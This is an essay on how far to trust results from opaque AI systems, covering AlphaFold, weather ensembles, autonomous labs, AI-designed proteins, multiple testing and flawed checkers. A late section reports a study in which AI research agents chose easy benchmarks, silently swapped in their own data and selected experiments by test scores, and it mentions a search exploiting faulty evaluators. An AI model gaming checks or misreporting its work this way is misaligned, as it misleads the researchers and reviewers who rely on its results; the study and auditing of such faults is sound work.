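For most proteins, relying on the system is the only realistic option. Scientists have determined the structures of more than 200,000 proteins by experiment, according to *Reliability of AlphaFold2 Models in Virtual Drug Screening*, while *Fold or flop* reports that AlphaFold's public database holds more than 200 million predictions. That is roughly one experimental structure for every thousand predictions. The gap is growing. Biohub, a research institute, has released an atlas of 1.1 billion predicted structures, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026).

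### What AlphaFold's confidence score measures

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and most of them fold into a compact shape. AlphaFold takes the order of the amino acids and predicts the shape. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score called pLDDT, short for predicted local distance difference test. The score is an estimate of the LDDT, which measures how closely a prediction matches a structure that scientists have determined by experiment. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* gives the calculation:

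1. Find every pair of atoms that lie within a chosen distance of each other in the experimental structure.
2. Work out for what fraction of those pairs the predicted distance is right to within 0.5 Å. (One ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring atoms in a protein are about 1.5 Å apart.)
3. Do the same with tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 Å, and average the four fractions.

Suppose there are four such pairs, and the prediction gets their distances wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å. The fractions are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 3/4, so the LDDT is about 0.56.

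This calculation requires an experimental structure, so when there is none, AlphaFold estimates the result. During training, the network's confidence head learned to predict how AlphaFold's structures would score against structures from X-ray crystallography and electron microscopy. For a new protein, the pLDDT estimates how well AlphaFold's structure would match the result of an experiment that nobody has done. By convention, a pLDDT of 0.9 or above counts as very high confidence, 0.7 to 0.9 as high, 0.5 to 0.7 as low, and anything less as very low.

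The score comes from the same opaque network as the structure, but it is better evidence than a network's own assurance that it has multiplied two factors correctly, because people have compared the scores with experiments. Rathkopf describes how DeepMind's researchers tested the scores of AlphaFold 3, the latest version, on proteins that were not in its training data. Low scores did pick out disordered regions, which are stretches of a protein with no stable shape. *Balancing speed and precision in protein folding* notes that pLDDT goes up with accuracy, but that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct structure.

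One reason is that the score measures only local accuracy. If a protein has two compact parts joined by a flexible link, a prediction could get each part right but misplace them relative to each other. The scores could still be high, because most pairs of nearby atoms lie within a single part.

Scores from different versions of AlphaFold are not comparable either. In *The three-dimensional structure prediction of human bitter taste receptor*, AlphaFold 3 gave lower scores than AlphaFold 2 for all 25 human bitter taste receptors, yet its predictions matched experiment better. The researchers suggest that the scores fell partly because AlphaFold 3 scores each atom instead of each amino acid.

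### Confident errors

AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a structure remains. Such models sometimes hallucinate, and AlphaFold 3 can produce a compact shape for a disordered region. Its developers greatly reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by adding training examples from an earlier model that represents disordered regions as long loops.

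The system therefore generates many candidate structures and ranks them. The ranking combines the confidence head's estimates with rules based on chemistry. It penalizes candidates in which atoms from different chains overlap, and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed to its surroundings, because disordered regions tend to be loose. DeepMind's researchers also tested the ranking on separate data. The top-ranked candidate became more accurate as the number of candidates increased, which would be unlikely if the ranking were unrelated to accuracy.

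AlphaFold 3's predictions can fail badly in a particular case. *Stable simulations do not guarantee functional engagement* compares them with experimental structures of the drug seladelpar attached to two related receptors. For one receptor, PPARα, all five predictions placed the drug within 2.3 to 2.6 Å of its true position, measured as a kind of average over its atoms. For the other, PPARγ, four predictions were off by 7.9 to 8.3 Å and one by only 3.5 Å. AlphaFold 3 ranked the closest prediction last, with a score of 0.71, compared with 0.76 or 0.77 for the others. Its top-ranked prediction therefore put the drug in the wrong place, and we know this only because researchers had determined the structure by experiment.

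Larger comparisons suggest that this result was not a fluke. Mo cites a 2025 analysis of 74 structures of GPCRs, a large family of receptors that many drugs act on. AlphaFold 3 got the receptors' overall shape right but often misplaced the molecules that attach to them. So parts of the same output file can deserve different levels of trust.

Some of the successes are weak evidence. In *Ultra-large virtual screening unveils potent agonists of the neuromodulatory orphan receptor GPR139*, AlphaFold 3 placed a molecule within 2.7 Å of its true position in a GPCR. The researchers warn that structures of this receptor were in AlphaFold 3's training data, so it may do less well on unstudied receptors. This objection doesn't apply to the seladelpar comparison, because both experimental structures date from after the training cutoff.

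AlphaFold is also less reliable for proteins unlike the ones scientists usually study. *AlphaFold3*, a review of the system's uses, describes tests with artificial proteins made of repeated sequences. AlphaFold 2 often predicted an implausible coiled shape for them with high confidence, while AlphaFold 3 did this less often and gave those shapes lower confidence scores. The review also reports that, in a set of 92 natural proteins that switch between two shapes, the system correctly predicted the alternative shape for only seven, and had often apparently memorized those from its training data.

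Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) conclude in their paper's title that AlphaFold predictions are "valuable hypotheses" that "accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination". Mo cites the paper for the point that even high-confidence predictions contain errors that the confidence scores don't reveal.

### One prediction or 200 million

Crystallographers already use AlphaFold's predictions as hypotheses. When they shine X-rays through a crystal, their detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, meaning how its waves line up with those of the other beams. They need both to work out the structure, and they can borrow the phases from a similar known structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have served this purpose even where no known structure was similar enough, including for a protein with a new kind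 of fold. The final structure still has to fit the measured beam strengths. Duede thinks scientists can safely use an opaque system this way, as a source of hints that they then confirm by other means.

A biologist who uses an untested structure, by contrast, believes it because AlphaFold has done well on other proteins. Suppose that 99% of its very high confidence predictions are good enough for some purpose. Among 100 million such predictions, a million would not be good enough, and nobody would know which. Those errors would hardly matter to someone estimating the average size of proteins across many species, but they would matter a great deal to someone about to spend years designing a drug for one protein.

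The record is also informative only if the tested proteins resemble the untested ones. If scientists chose 300 predictions at random, tested them all and found no serious errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the predictions had such errors, whether the database held a million structures or a billion. But the existing experimental structures are not a random sample. Scientists choose proteins that interest them and that hold still enough to measure, and AlphaFold learned from the resulting structures. Mo asks which predictions will get tested when experiments can't keep up. If scientists test only the ones they find interesting, we won't learn the error rate for the rest.

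### Reliability instead of transparency

Mizrahi would say that nothing can entitle people to believe the network's outputs if nobody can follow its reasoning and nobody will test most of them, at least while such systems remain black boxes. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offered a more hopeful answer, computational reliabilism, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They treat opacity as a problem about justification. Adapting Humphreys' definition, they call a process opaque to people who can't access and survey every step of the justification for its result. They look for support for the result outside the process instead.

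*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the idea from computer simulations to machine learning. It holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. This covers how the algorithm tends to behave, not only its past record. Evidence of reliability comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which include the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it and the research community's judgement. Durán compares this to a microscope, which people trust because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know roughly what they should see, and other scientists can accept or reject what those users report.

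Durán doesn't think accuracy is enough to justify a result. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of people who were wanted by the police or had been convicted, and claimed that it could recognise criminals by their faces. It scored 0.95 on AUC, the measure the aftershock researchers used. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing.

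The test with random labels is good evidence that the network hadn't just memorized the photographs. It had found a real difference between the two groups, but the test can't show what the difference was. It could have come from how people collected the photographs. Durán argues that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing, from facial traits alone, that anyone is a criminal, however well the network sorted the photographs. An indicator from outside the algorithm, such as what scientists know about the causes of crime, should have stopped them from drawing that conclusion.

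The definition is too loose, because an algorithm can be reliable for one use and not for another. AlphaFold 3 usually gets the shape of a GPCR right but often misplaces the molecule attached to it, so whether it is reliable depends on which of the two a researcher needs. "Most of the time" is also too weak a standard, because an algorithm that was right 60% of the time would meet it, and few people would rely on that algorithm to design a drug.

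Rathkopf reports a deeper objection from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado. Alvarado argues that scientists need to know how and why a model fails before they can rely on it in rigorous work. They can often trace an error in a traditional model with a few equations to a particular term and correct it, but they generally can't do this with a deep neural network. So unless computational reliabilism can explain errors from inside the network, which opacity prevents, its judgements of reliability will be too weak for rigorous science.

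Rathkopf proposes judging the reliability of the whole workflow instead of the model alone. Scientists don't need to know which weights cause an error if they know when errors of that kind occur and can catch them afterwards. AlphaFold 3's diffusion model still hallucinates in disordered regions, but ranking the candidates removes many of the bad ones, and low pLDDT scores flag many of the errors that remain. The workflow can therefore be more reliable than the diffusion model alone.

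These filters have to draw on knowledge of proteins as well as the training data, because comparing outputs only with known examples can't distinguish a discovery from a mistake. Other researchers have proposed discarding outputs that fall in regions where real data are rare, and their method removed 95% of such outputs on small test problems. Rathkopf objects that in science an output unlike anything in the training data may be a discovery.

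This is the best reply to Alvarado I have found, but it has to be established separately for each use. For disordered regions, scientists know the typical error and have a tested warning sign.

The warning sign can mislead about the position of a drug, as it did in the PPARγ case, where the ranking put the best prediction last. A reliable workflow for predicting drug positions would need a further check, such as an experiment on the drug and receptor in question.

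Rathkopf also holds that people can gain knowledge from a reliable workflow without knowing that it is reliable. That may be right as an account of knowledge, but a biologist who has to decide whether to use a structure needs evidence about the workflow.

### A forecast with 512 versions

Rathkopf's other case is SEEDS, a system for weather forecasting. Small errors in measuring today's weather grow quickly, so forecasters run their equations many times from slightly different starting points and see how far the results agree. Each run takes a lot of computing, so SEEDS starts from a few conventional runs and uses a diffusion model to generate many more. A typical set, or ensemble, has 512 members, each a complete map of the world's weather on one future date.

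Some of these maps may be physically impossible. The drop in air pressure from the bottom of a layer of air to the top depends on the weight of the air in it. Warm air is lighter than cold air, so a warm layer has to be thicker to produce the same drop. A generated map could show a temperature and a thickness that are each plausible but can't occur together. There are too many relationships like this to test them all, and the SEEDS developers acknowledge that they can't rule out such errors.

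Rathkopf argues that the forecasts can be reliable anyway, because each map contributes so little to them. Suppose 154 of the 512 maps, or 30%, show rain in a certain place, and ten of the 512 are impossible. Even if all ten were wrong in the same direction, correcting them would leave the share between 28% and 32%.

The same ten impossible maps matter much more for a rare event. If five maps, about 1% of the total, show a cyclone, all five could be among those ten. Forecasters want large ensembles partly to estimate the chances of cyclones and extreme heat, so this reassurance is weakest where SEEDS would be most useful. Rathkopf does require that bad maps be neither too common nor too closely correlated, but an error rate that is harmless for ordinary rain may be far too high for cyclones.

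Nor does rain on 30% of the maps automatically mean a 30% chance of rain, since the maps are products of a model and not a random sample of possible Thursdays. Forecasters have to compare their probabilities with what happened. One measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. If they forecast a 30% chance on 100 days and it rains on 30 of them, the average is

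(30 × 0.7² + 70 × 0.3²) / 100 = 0.21

If it rains on 60 of them, the average is 0.33. A lower average is better. The developers of SEEDS used this measure, among others, on past weather they had kept out of the training data.

Forecasters have an advantage over biologists because they can eventually check every forecast against the actual weather. They still need a reason to expect that a method that worked on past weather will work next month. Rathkopf points out that this requires knowing which conditions affect the method's performance, not just having a long list of successes.

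Both cases depend on what scientists already knew, about disordered proteins in one and the atmosphere in the other. Rathkopf concludes that without such mature knowledge, a reliable workflow around a generative model may be impossible to build. That conclusion is plausible for outputs that nobody will test. Where tests are easy to run, people can make progress with much less theory by trying everything the model suggests, but then the tests justify the results and the workflow only supplies candidates.

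### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

Even well-established knowledge doesn't help if nobody builds it into the workflow. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (November 2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. They reported that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. The targets were compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software, including machine-learning models, interpreted the X-ray patterns and decided whether each attempt had succeeded.

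Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the same results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none of the materials was new. They thought about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

Disorder here means that different metals share the same positions in a crystal at random, whereas the calculations had assumed that each metal has its own positions. X-rays can be used to distinguish the two cases. For example, if metals A and B alternate in a row of atoms, the arrangement repeats every two atoms. If they are mixed at random, every position is the same on average, so the average arrangement repeats at every atom. The longer repeat produces extra peaks in the X-ray pattern. If those peaks should be visible but are missing, the sample is not the ordered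 compound, even if every other peak matches.

The extra peaks can be very faint. Their strength depends on the square of the difference between how strongly A and B scatter X-rays, and an atom's scattering strength is roughly proportional to its number of electrons. Magnesium has 12 electrons and zinc has 30, so in this simple row the extra peaks would be about 18% as strong as the main ones, from (30 − 12)² / (30 + 12)². For iron and nickel, with 26 and 28, they would be about 0.14% as strong, and an ordinary measurement could easily miss them.

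The Berkeley team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a human expert could analyse the patterns more carefully. That defence is reasonable for the robots, which did make and measure the samples, but weaker for the claim to 41 new compounds, which depended on the analysis. Chemists have long known about disorder, but the automated analysis didn't account for it well enough. Although the A-Lab had run an experiment on every prediction, people still disagreed about what the experiments had found.

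### OpenAI's protein designs

Laboratory tests gave clearer results for a set of proteins that OpenAI's models designed. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (24 November 2026) that its general-purpose models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins, each meant to bind to one of five target proteins. A partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

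Each of the 35 working designs has its own supporting measurement, and the 287 failures don't count against it. The success rate matters for designs that nobody has tested yet. At a success rate of 10.9%, a batch of 20 new designs has about a 90% chance of including at least one that works, if successes are independent and the new target is typical.

The second condition is doubtful. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news item, lists 18 successes for the target IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rate was 28% for IL-17A and under 2% for TrkA. At the TrkA rate, testing 20 designs would give only about a 27% chance of a success. The single TrkA success is also less secure than the 18 for IL-17A, because a test with a 1% false-positive rate could easily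 produce one false success in 64 attempts.

The 10.9% success rate is for a workflow that combined GPT-6.2 with specialized biology models, which supplied the amino acid sequences for its designs and helped choose which ones to test. 凤凰网 contrasts this rate with the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. Because success rates differ so much between targets, the comparison would mean more if both systems had designed proteins for the same targets.

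Other experiments in the release had much higher success rates. When the models redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, 128 of 182 new sequences bound (70%). In another experiment, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of five therapeutic antibodies still bound (66%). Both tasks started from proteins that already had a suitable overall structure, so these rates don't show that GPT-6 could do as well from scratch. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug. As oaoage notes, later tests check whether the proteins are specific, stable, biologically active and safe.

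Anthropic has run a similar campaign with Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 354 designs bound, on 14 of 15 targets, and gives 10% to 15% as the typical industry success rate. Anthropic puts the number of designs at 1,320, so about 27% succeeded. It left out another 120 designs for a sixteenth target, which clumped together during the tests and gave no usable measurements. Counting them as failures would lower the rate to about 25%. Leaving them out seems fair because a test that gave no reading is not evidence that a design failed, and because Anthropic disclosed the exclusion and reported every design's outcome, so readers can calculate the rate either way.

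## When does the way a result was found affect how far to believe it?

Readers need to know about Claude's failed protein designs to work out how often its designs succeed. They don't need to know about FunSearch's failed attempts to judge one of its cap sets, because checking every pair of points rules out every way the set could be invalid. After that check, facts about the search can add almost no further reason to believe the set is valid.

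Statistical evidence works differently. It supports a hypothesis because the data would be surprising if the hypothesis were false, and how surprising they are depends on how many chances the researchers had to find something. So people can't judge the strength of the evidence without knowing something about how the search was done.

### Ten thousand false hypotheses

Suppose a system proposes 10,000 hypotheses about which genes affect a disease, and all of them are false. Researchers test each one at the 5% level, so a hypothesis passes if chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong as the one observed no more than 5% of the time. About 500 will pass. A reader who sees a paper about just one of these, with its data and calculations, may find no mistake in it, because the problem is that the paper leaves out the other 9,999 tests. The number 10,000 is plausible, since Mo uses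 the same figure for the configurations an AI agent might explore overnight.

Even a striking result can be weak evidence if researchers found it by testing many hypotheses. Suppose chance alone would produce a pattern this strong in only one of 1,000 tests. If the researchers tested one hypothesis, the pattern is good evidence for it. If they ran 1,000 independent tests and reported the best result, they had about a 63% chance of finding a pattern that strong even if every hypothesis was false.

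The simplest way to correct for this, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, a hypothesis passes only if chance would produce its pattern less than once in 200,000 tests. This keeps the risk of even one false success at 5% or below, but it also rejects many real effects that are too weak to pass.

Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a less strict method in 1995, which allows some false successes but limits their share of all successes. Suppose 60 of the 10,000 hypotheses have patterns that chance would produce no more than 3 times in 10,000. If nearly all the hypotheses are false, chance should account for about 3 of those 60, or 5%. The method selects the longest list of successes for which this estimate stays within the chosen limit.

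Both corrections require the number of tests, which can be hard to count even when everyone is honest. A researcher who could clean the data in three ways, measure the outcome in four and look at either of two age groups has 24 possible tests. If the tests were independent and there were no real effect, there would still be a 71% chance of at least one passing. Trying such variations until one passes is called p-hacking. Researchers may do it without realising, because they might run only three or four of the 24 tests before they stop.

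### Fresh data and worn-out tests

Fresh data can make the number of earlier attempts irrelevant. If the researchers pick one of their 500 successes and test it on data that played no part in the search, a false hypothesis again has only a 5% chance of passing, whether they picked it from 10,000 hypotheses or from ten. If they retest all 500, they should expect about 25 to pass a second time and about one to pass a third. But the new data must be free of the old data's faults. Testing on more identity photographs from the same sources would not have exposed the flaw in Wu and Zhang's claim about criminals' faces.

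In machine learning, a test set serves as fresh data, but it stops being fresh if developers keep using it. If 10,000 programs answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, they will get 50% right on average, but the best of them will get about 56%. If its developer publishes only that score, the program will appear to do better than chance.

A developer who uses the scores as feedback can do much better with far fewer attempts. Suppose the developer takes 400 programs that answer at random, reverses all the answers of any program that scores below 50%, and then answers each question by majority vote. The vote will get about 69% of the questions right, although nobody has looked at the correct answers. Each score carries a little information about those answers, and the vote combines it. On 1,000 new questions, a vote of the same programs with the same reversals would score about 50%.

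The safest remedy is to use the test set once, at the end. If developers used it more than once, readers need to know how many times and whether the developers changed anything in response to the scores.

### Can the same data suggest a hypothesis and test it?

The philosopher John Worrall argues that data used to build a hypothesis generally can't also test the theory behind it. In one of his examples, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp, so physicists have to measure it. They can shine the light through two narrow slits 0.1 millimetres apart onto a screen a metre away, where bright bands appear about 5.9 millimetres apart. According to the theory, the wavelength is the spacing of the bands times the distance between the slits, divided by the distance to the screen, which gives 590 nanometres.

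The theory was bound to fit the bands, because the physicists chose this wavelength to make it fit. For Worrall, the bands support the figure of 590 nanometres for anyone who already accepts the wave theory, but they don't support the theory itself. With the wavelength settled, the theory predicts that a single slit 0.1 millimetres wide will produce a central bright band about 11.8 millimetres across. That prediction could be wrong, so a second experiment that tests it can support the theory.

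Worrall's rule depends on how people used the data, not when they collected them. Astronomers had known for over half a century that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein did not adjust any quantity in general relativity to match the drift, so the drift counts in the theory's favour even though it was already known.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks that using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it is often harmless. She cares whether the test was severe, meaning that it would very probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it was false. Suppose a teacher averages a class's scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and gets 1,121. The hypothesis that the class average is 1,121 came from the data, and the same data establish it, because if the average had been different, the calculation would almost certainly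 have given a different number.

Picking the best of 10,000 hypotheses, by contrast, is nearly certain to produce a success even if all of them are false, so the success doesn't test the chosen hypothesis. Mayo's standard is the more useful one for machine search because it lets a system learn from data but requires an estimate of how often the whole procedure, including the selection, would produce an equally good result if there were nothing to find.

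The opposing view is that only the relation between hypothesis and data counts. John Maynard Keynes held in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that it makes no difference whether someone thought of a hypothesis before or after examining the data. The view is attractive because, if it were false, two scientists could have the same hypothesis and the same data, yet one would have better evidence merely because she thought of the hypothesis before seeing the data.

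This view does seem to make some silly hypotheses look good. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times, writes down the result, and then proposes that the coin was rigged to land in exactly that order. This hypothesis makes the data certain, while a fair coin had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing them. Mayo uses examples of this kind against the view. Its defenders, many of whom use Bayes' theorem to revise probabilities in the light of evidence, reply that a hypothesis also needs some initial plausibility. Nobody had a reason before the tosses to favour any of the 1,024 possible orders, so each gets 1/1,024 of whatever probability people gave to the coin being rigged. This lower starting probability exactly cancels the hypothesis's advantage in explaining the data, so the coin is no more likely to be rigged than before.

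The reply also works for large searches. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 hypotheses are true and the tests detect eight of them. About 500 false ones also pass, so a hypothesis that passes has less than a 2% chance of being true. On this view, the chance is low because the hypotheses were implausible from the start, not because so many were tested. If a researcher had picked one at random and tested only that one, a pass would leave it just as unlikely to be true.

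I find this convincing for a reader who sees all the results and can judge how plausible each hypothesis was, but few readers can do both. If a paper presents one success, the reader also has to consider how that result was selected, and a careful Bayesian will treat the selection as part of the evidence. When a hypothesis comes from an opaque system, people may also have little to judge its plausibility by except how often the system's earlier suggestions proved correct. Both sides then need to know something about the search, although they use that information differently.

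### How good does a checker have to be?

The same arithmetic applies to any checker that sometimes accepts a wrong answer. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a system's candidates is correct, and the checker accepts all the correct ones but also 1 in 100 of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, it accepts 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so an accepted candidate has about a 9% chance of being correct.

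If the checker wrongly accepts only 1 in a million, the result is very different. Out of a million candidates, 1,000 are correct and pass, and about one wrong candidate gets through. An accepted candidate is then about 99.9% likely to be correct. In general, if p is the share of candidates that are correct and f is the share of wrong ones that the checker accepts, the probability is

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

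The probability that an accepted candidate is correct depends on both:

| Share of candidates that are correct | Checker wrongly accepts 1 in 100 | Checker wrongly accepts 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 50% |

How far to believe a candidate depends almost entirely on its source when the checker is the weaker one, but with the stronger checker the source hardly matters unless it is almost always wrong. A person who multiplies out Fermat's factors can repeat the multiplication until a mistake is almost impossible, and can then ignore where the factors came from.

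Repetition also helps a weak checker if the checks make their mistakes independently. Two checks that each accept 1 wrong candidate in 100 would together accept 1 in 10,000, which raises the 9% to about 91%. A third would raise it to 99.9%. Running the same faulty program three times adds nothing, because it will make the same mistake each time.

### When the search learns from the checker

These figures apply when the search isn't directed toward the checker's mistakes. Repeated attempts alone don't change them. If a system keeps submitting random candidates until the weaker checker accepts one, it ensures that something gets accepted, but that candidate is still 9% likely to be correct.

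The odds change if the system uses the checker's responses to decide what to try next. Suppose 1 wrong candidate in a million has a particular flaw that the checker always misses. The checker will do very well in tests on ordinary mistakes. But if the search finds a candidate with the flaw and it scores highly, the search will generate more like it, as AlphaEvolve did with its faulty evaluators. Once a tenth of the wrong candidates have the flaw, the chance that an accepted candidate is correct falls from 99.9% to about 1%, even if the checker and the share of correct candidates (1 in 1,000) stay the same.

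Feedback can also raise the share of correct candidates. It helps or harms depending on whether the search can reach correct answers more easily than loopholes. If a problem has no correct answer, such as proving a false statement, the search can find only loopholes.

It therefore matters whether the checker cited as evidence also guided the search. If it did, researchers should run a second checker that gave the search no feedback, for the same reason they would test a hypothesis on fresh data. A proof checker written after the search ends is a good choice, as long as it doesn't repeat the first one's bugs. A second checker for a cap set takes a few lines of code, but independently checking a whole research project is much harder.

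### What a finished paper leaves out

Some AI systems now carry out entire projects, from the idea to the experiments to the written paper, and a few of their papers have passed peer review. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four faults:

- choosing easy benchmarks, the standard tasks on which researchers compare methods
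- letting information from the test data leak into training
- reporting whichever measure of success looks best
- trying several methods on the test data and reporting the winner

Language models have read about most public datasets, so the researchers invented a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The researchers controlled the rules and the difficulty, so they knew what an honest result would look like.

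To test for the first fault, the researchers offered 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names, listed the best score so far on each, and asked for a choice of four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, whatever order the datasets were in. The AI Scientist v2, however, favoured easy datasets. The easiest fifth made up 47% of its choices, compared with 18% when the researchers left out the earlier scores.

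To check for leaks, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label at random. A method that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Neither system had seen them. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs, and close to that in a fourth. It had replaced the data it was given with a smaller sample or with data it had made itself, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. A reader of such a paper would be judging a result on a different problem from the one in the title.

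The researchers found no sign that either system chose measures to make its results look better. They had supplied two equally good measures and arranged the errors so that one would come out lower than the other. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions listed first, while The AI Scientist v2 often replaced both with something else.

The fourth and clearest fault was that both systems have access to the test results when they score their own experiments to decide which to pursue or report. The researchers took sets of five experiments, ranked by how well they did on the training and validation data. Validation data are a separate portion that developers may use to choose between methods. The researchers then reversed the test results, so that the best experiment had the worst test score, and changed nothing else. Before the swap, the AI Scientist v2 chose the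 best experiment 82% of the time and never chose the worst. Afterward, it chose the best 32% of the time and the worst 49%. Agent Laboratory chose the best 79% of the time before the swap and 44% afterward.

This shows that test scores influence which method is selected, but not how much this selection inflates published results. With five equally good methods and 10,000 test items, as in this experiment, picking the highest score would add only about half a percentage point. The effect would be much larger with a small test set, or with a system that goes through hundreds of rounds of improvement.

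Luo and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could catch these faults. For each fault, the model judged whether it was present in each of 200 projects. Half of the projects had the fault, so guessing would be right half the time. Some faults were too rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them by hand.

| Fault | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
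|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misleading measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The auditor did no better than chance when given only the paper. A human expert or a newer model might learn more from a paper, but nobody can count failed experiments that the paper doesn't mention. The researchers recommend that journals require the logs and code for AI-generated research.

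That seems right, though the auditor was a weak checker even when it had everything. It caught 78% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a fault, only about 22% of its flags would be correct. Such an auditor can help decide which logs a person should read, but it can't replace that person.

### Does relevant history simply become part of the justification?

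Mizrahi's argument would keep discovery and justification separate even here. If an idea's origin is relevant to its truth, people should assess that origin as part of the justification, "independently of its discovery". If Kekulé's dream had been relevant to the structure of benzene, it would have counted as one of the methods supporting the hypothesis, and chemists would have rejected it because dreams aren't a reliable method.

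This reply works as a classification. A statistician who divides a 5% significance threshold by 10,000 has correctly made a fact about the search part of the justification. The genetic fallacy also remains a fallacy under this reply, because many facts about an idea's origin have no bearing on whether it is true. Mizrahi repeats the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of people who dismissed the theory of relativity because Einstein was Jewish. Ronald Giere has suggested that Reichenbach drew his distinction partly to rule out that kind of argument.

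But the reply gives up the advantage that made the distinction attractive for opaque systems, which was that people could assess the justification without asking about the search. They can still do this for a cap set. To assess the best of 10,000 hypotheses, though, they need to know how many were tried. Even if that number counts as part of the justification, they have to get it from whoever ran the search.

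Mizrahi also suggests that an idea's origin in a black box is irrelevant to its justification because nobody can assess the process that produced it, but a process can be relevant even when nobody can assess it. If a company refuses to say how many hypotheses its system tried, the number matters just as much as if the company had disclosed it.

Most of the history that matters here can be recorded even when the search is opaque. An ordinary log can show how many genes a network proposed, which data it used and which scores it received, even though nobody can say why it proposed one gene before another. An exception is what a model learned in training. Developers may not know everything in the training data, and if it included a test question, the model may have answered correctly only because it memorized the answer.

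### Who deserves the credit?

A result's history can matter even when its truth is not in doubt. In November 2026 a committee of five experts reported on OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies physicists' account of the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, so the hard question was whether the proof established the theorem OpenAI had announced. At first the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory is Yang–Mills theory. The committee devised stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

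The same statement says that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". Correcting the credits would not change the proof, and no Lean kernel could have detected the omission, because a proof's validity does not depend on its references.

Mathematicians had made similar complaints in August about two of the ten results from OpenAI's model Astra. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that one of the two improves the limit on how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University says its central argument first appeared in a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, and that OpenAI presented it as new. Miller called this deliberate and said it "points to research misconduct".

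Anyone can test the first accusation by comparing the two papers. If the argument is the same, OpenAI should cite Miller even if the model worked it out independently. Whether anyone acted deliberately is a separate question that depends on what people at OpenAI knew, which the papers can't show.

The other complaint was about a result on groups, which are collections of symmetries or similar operations. Astra proved that there is a group that can't be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way, which settled a long-standing question. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned until he and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

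Fournier-Facio thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, and blames the company's publicity. OpenAI later reworded its claim of a decade without progress. It told Scientific American that it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. The original wording had also made the results look like stronger evidence of Astra's ability, because combining two recent ideas is a smaller achievement than making progress on a problem on which everyone else was stuck.

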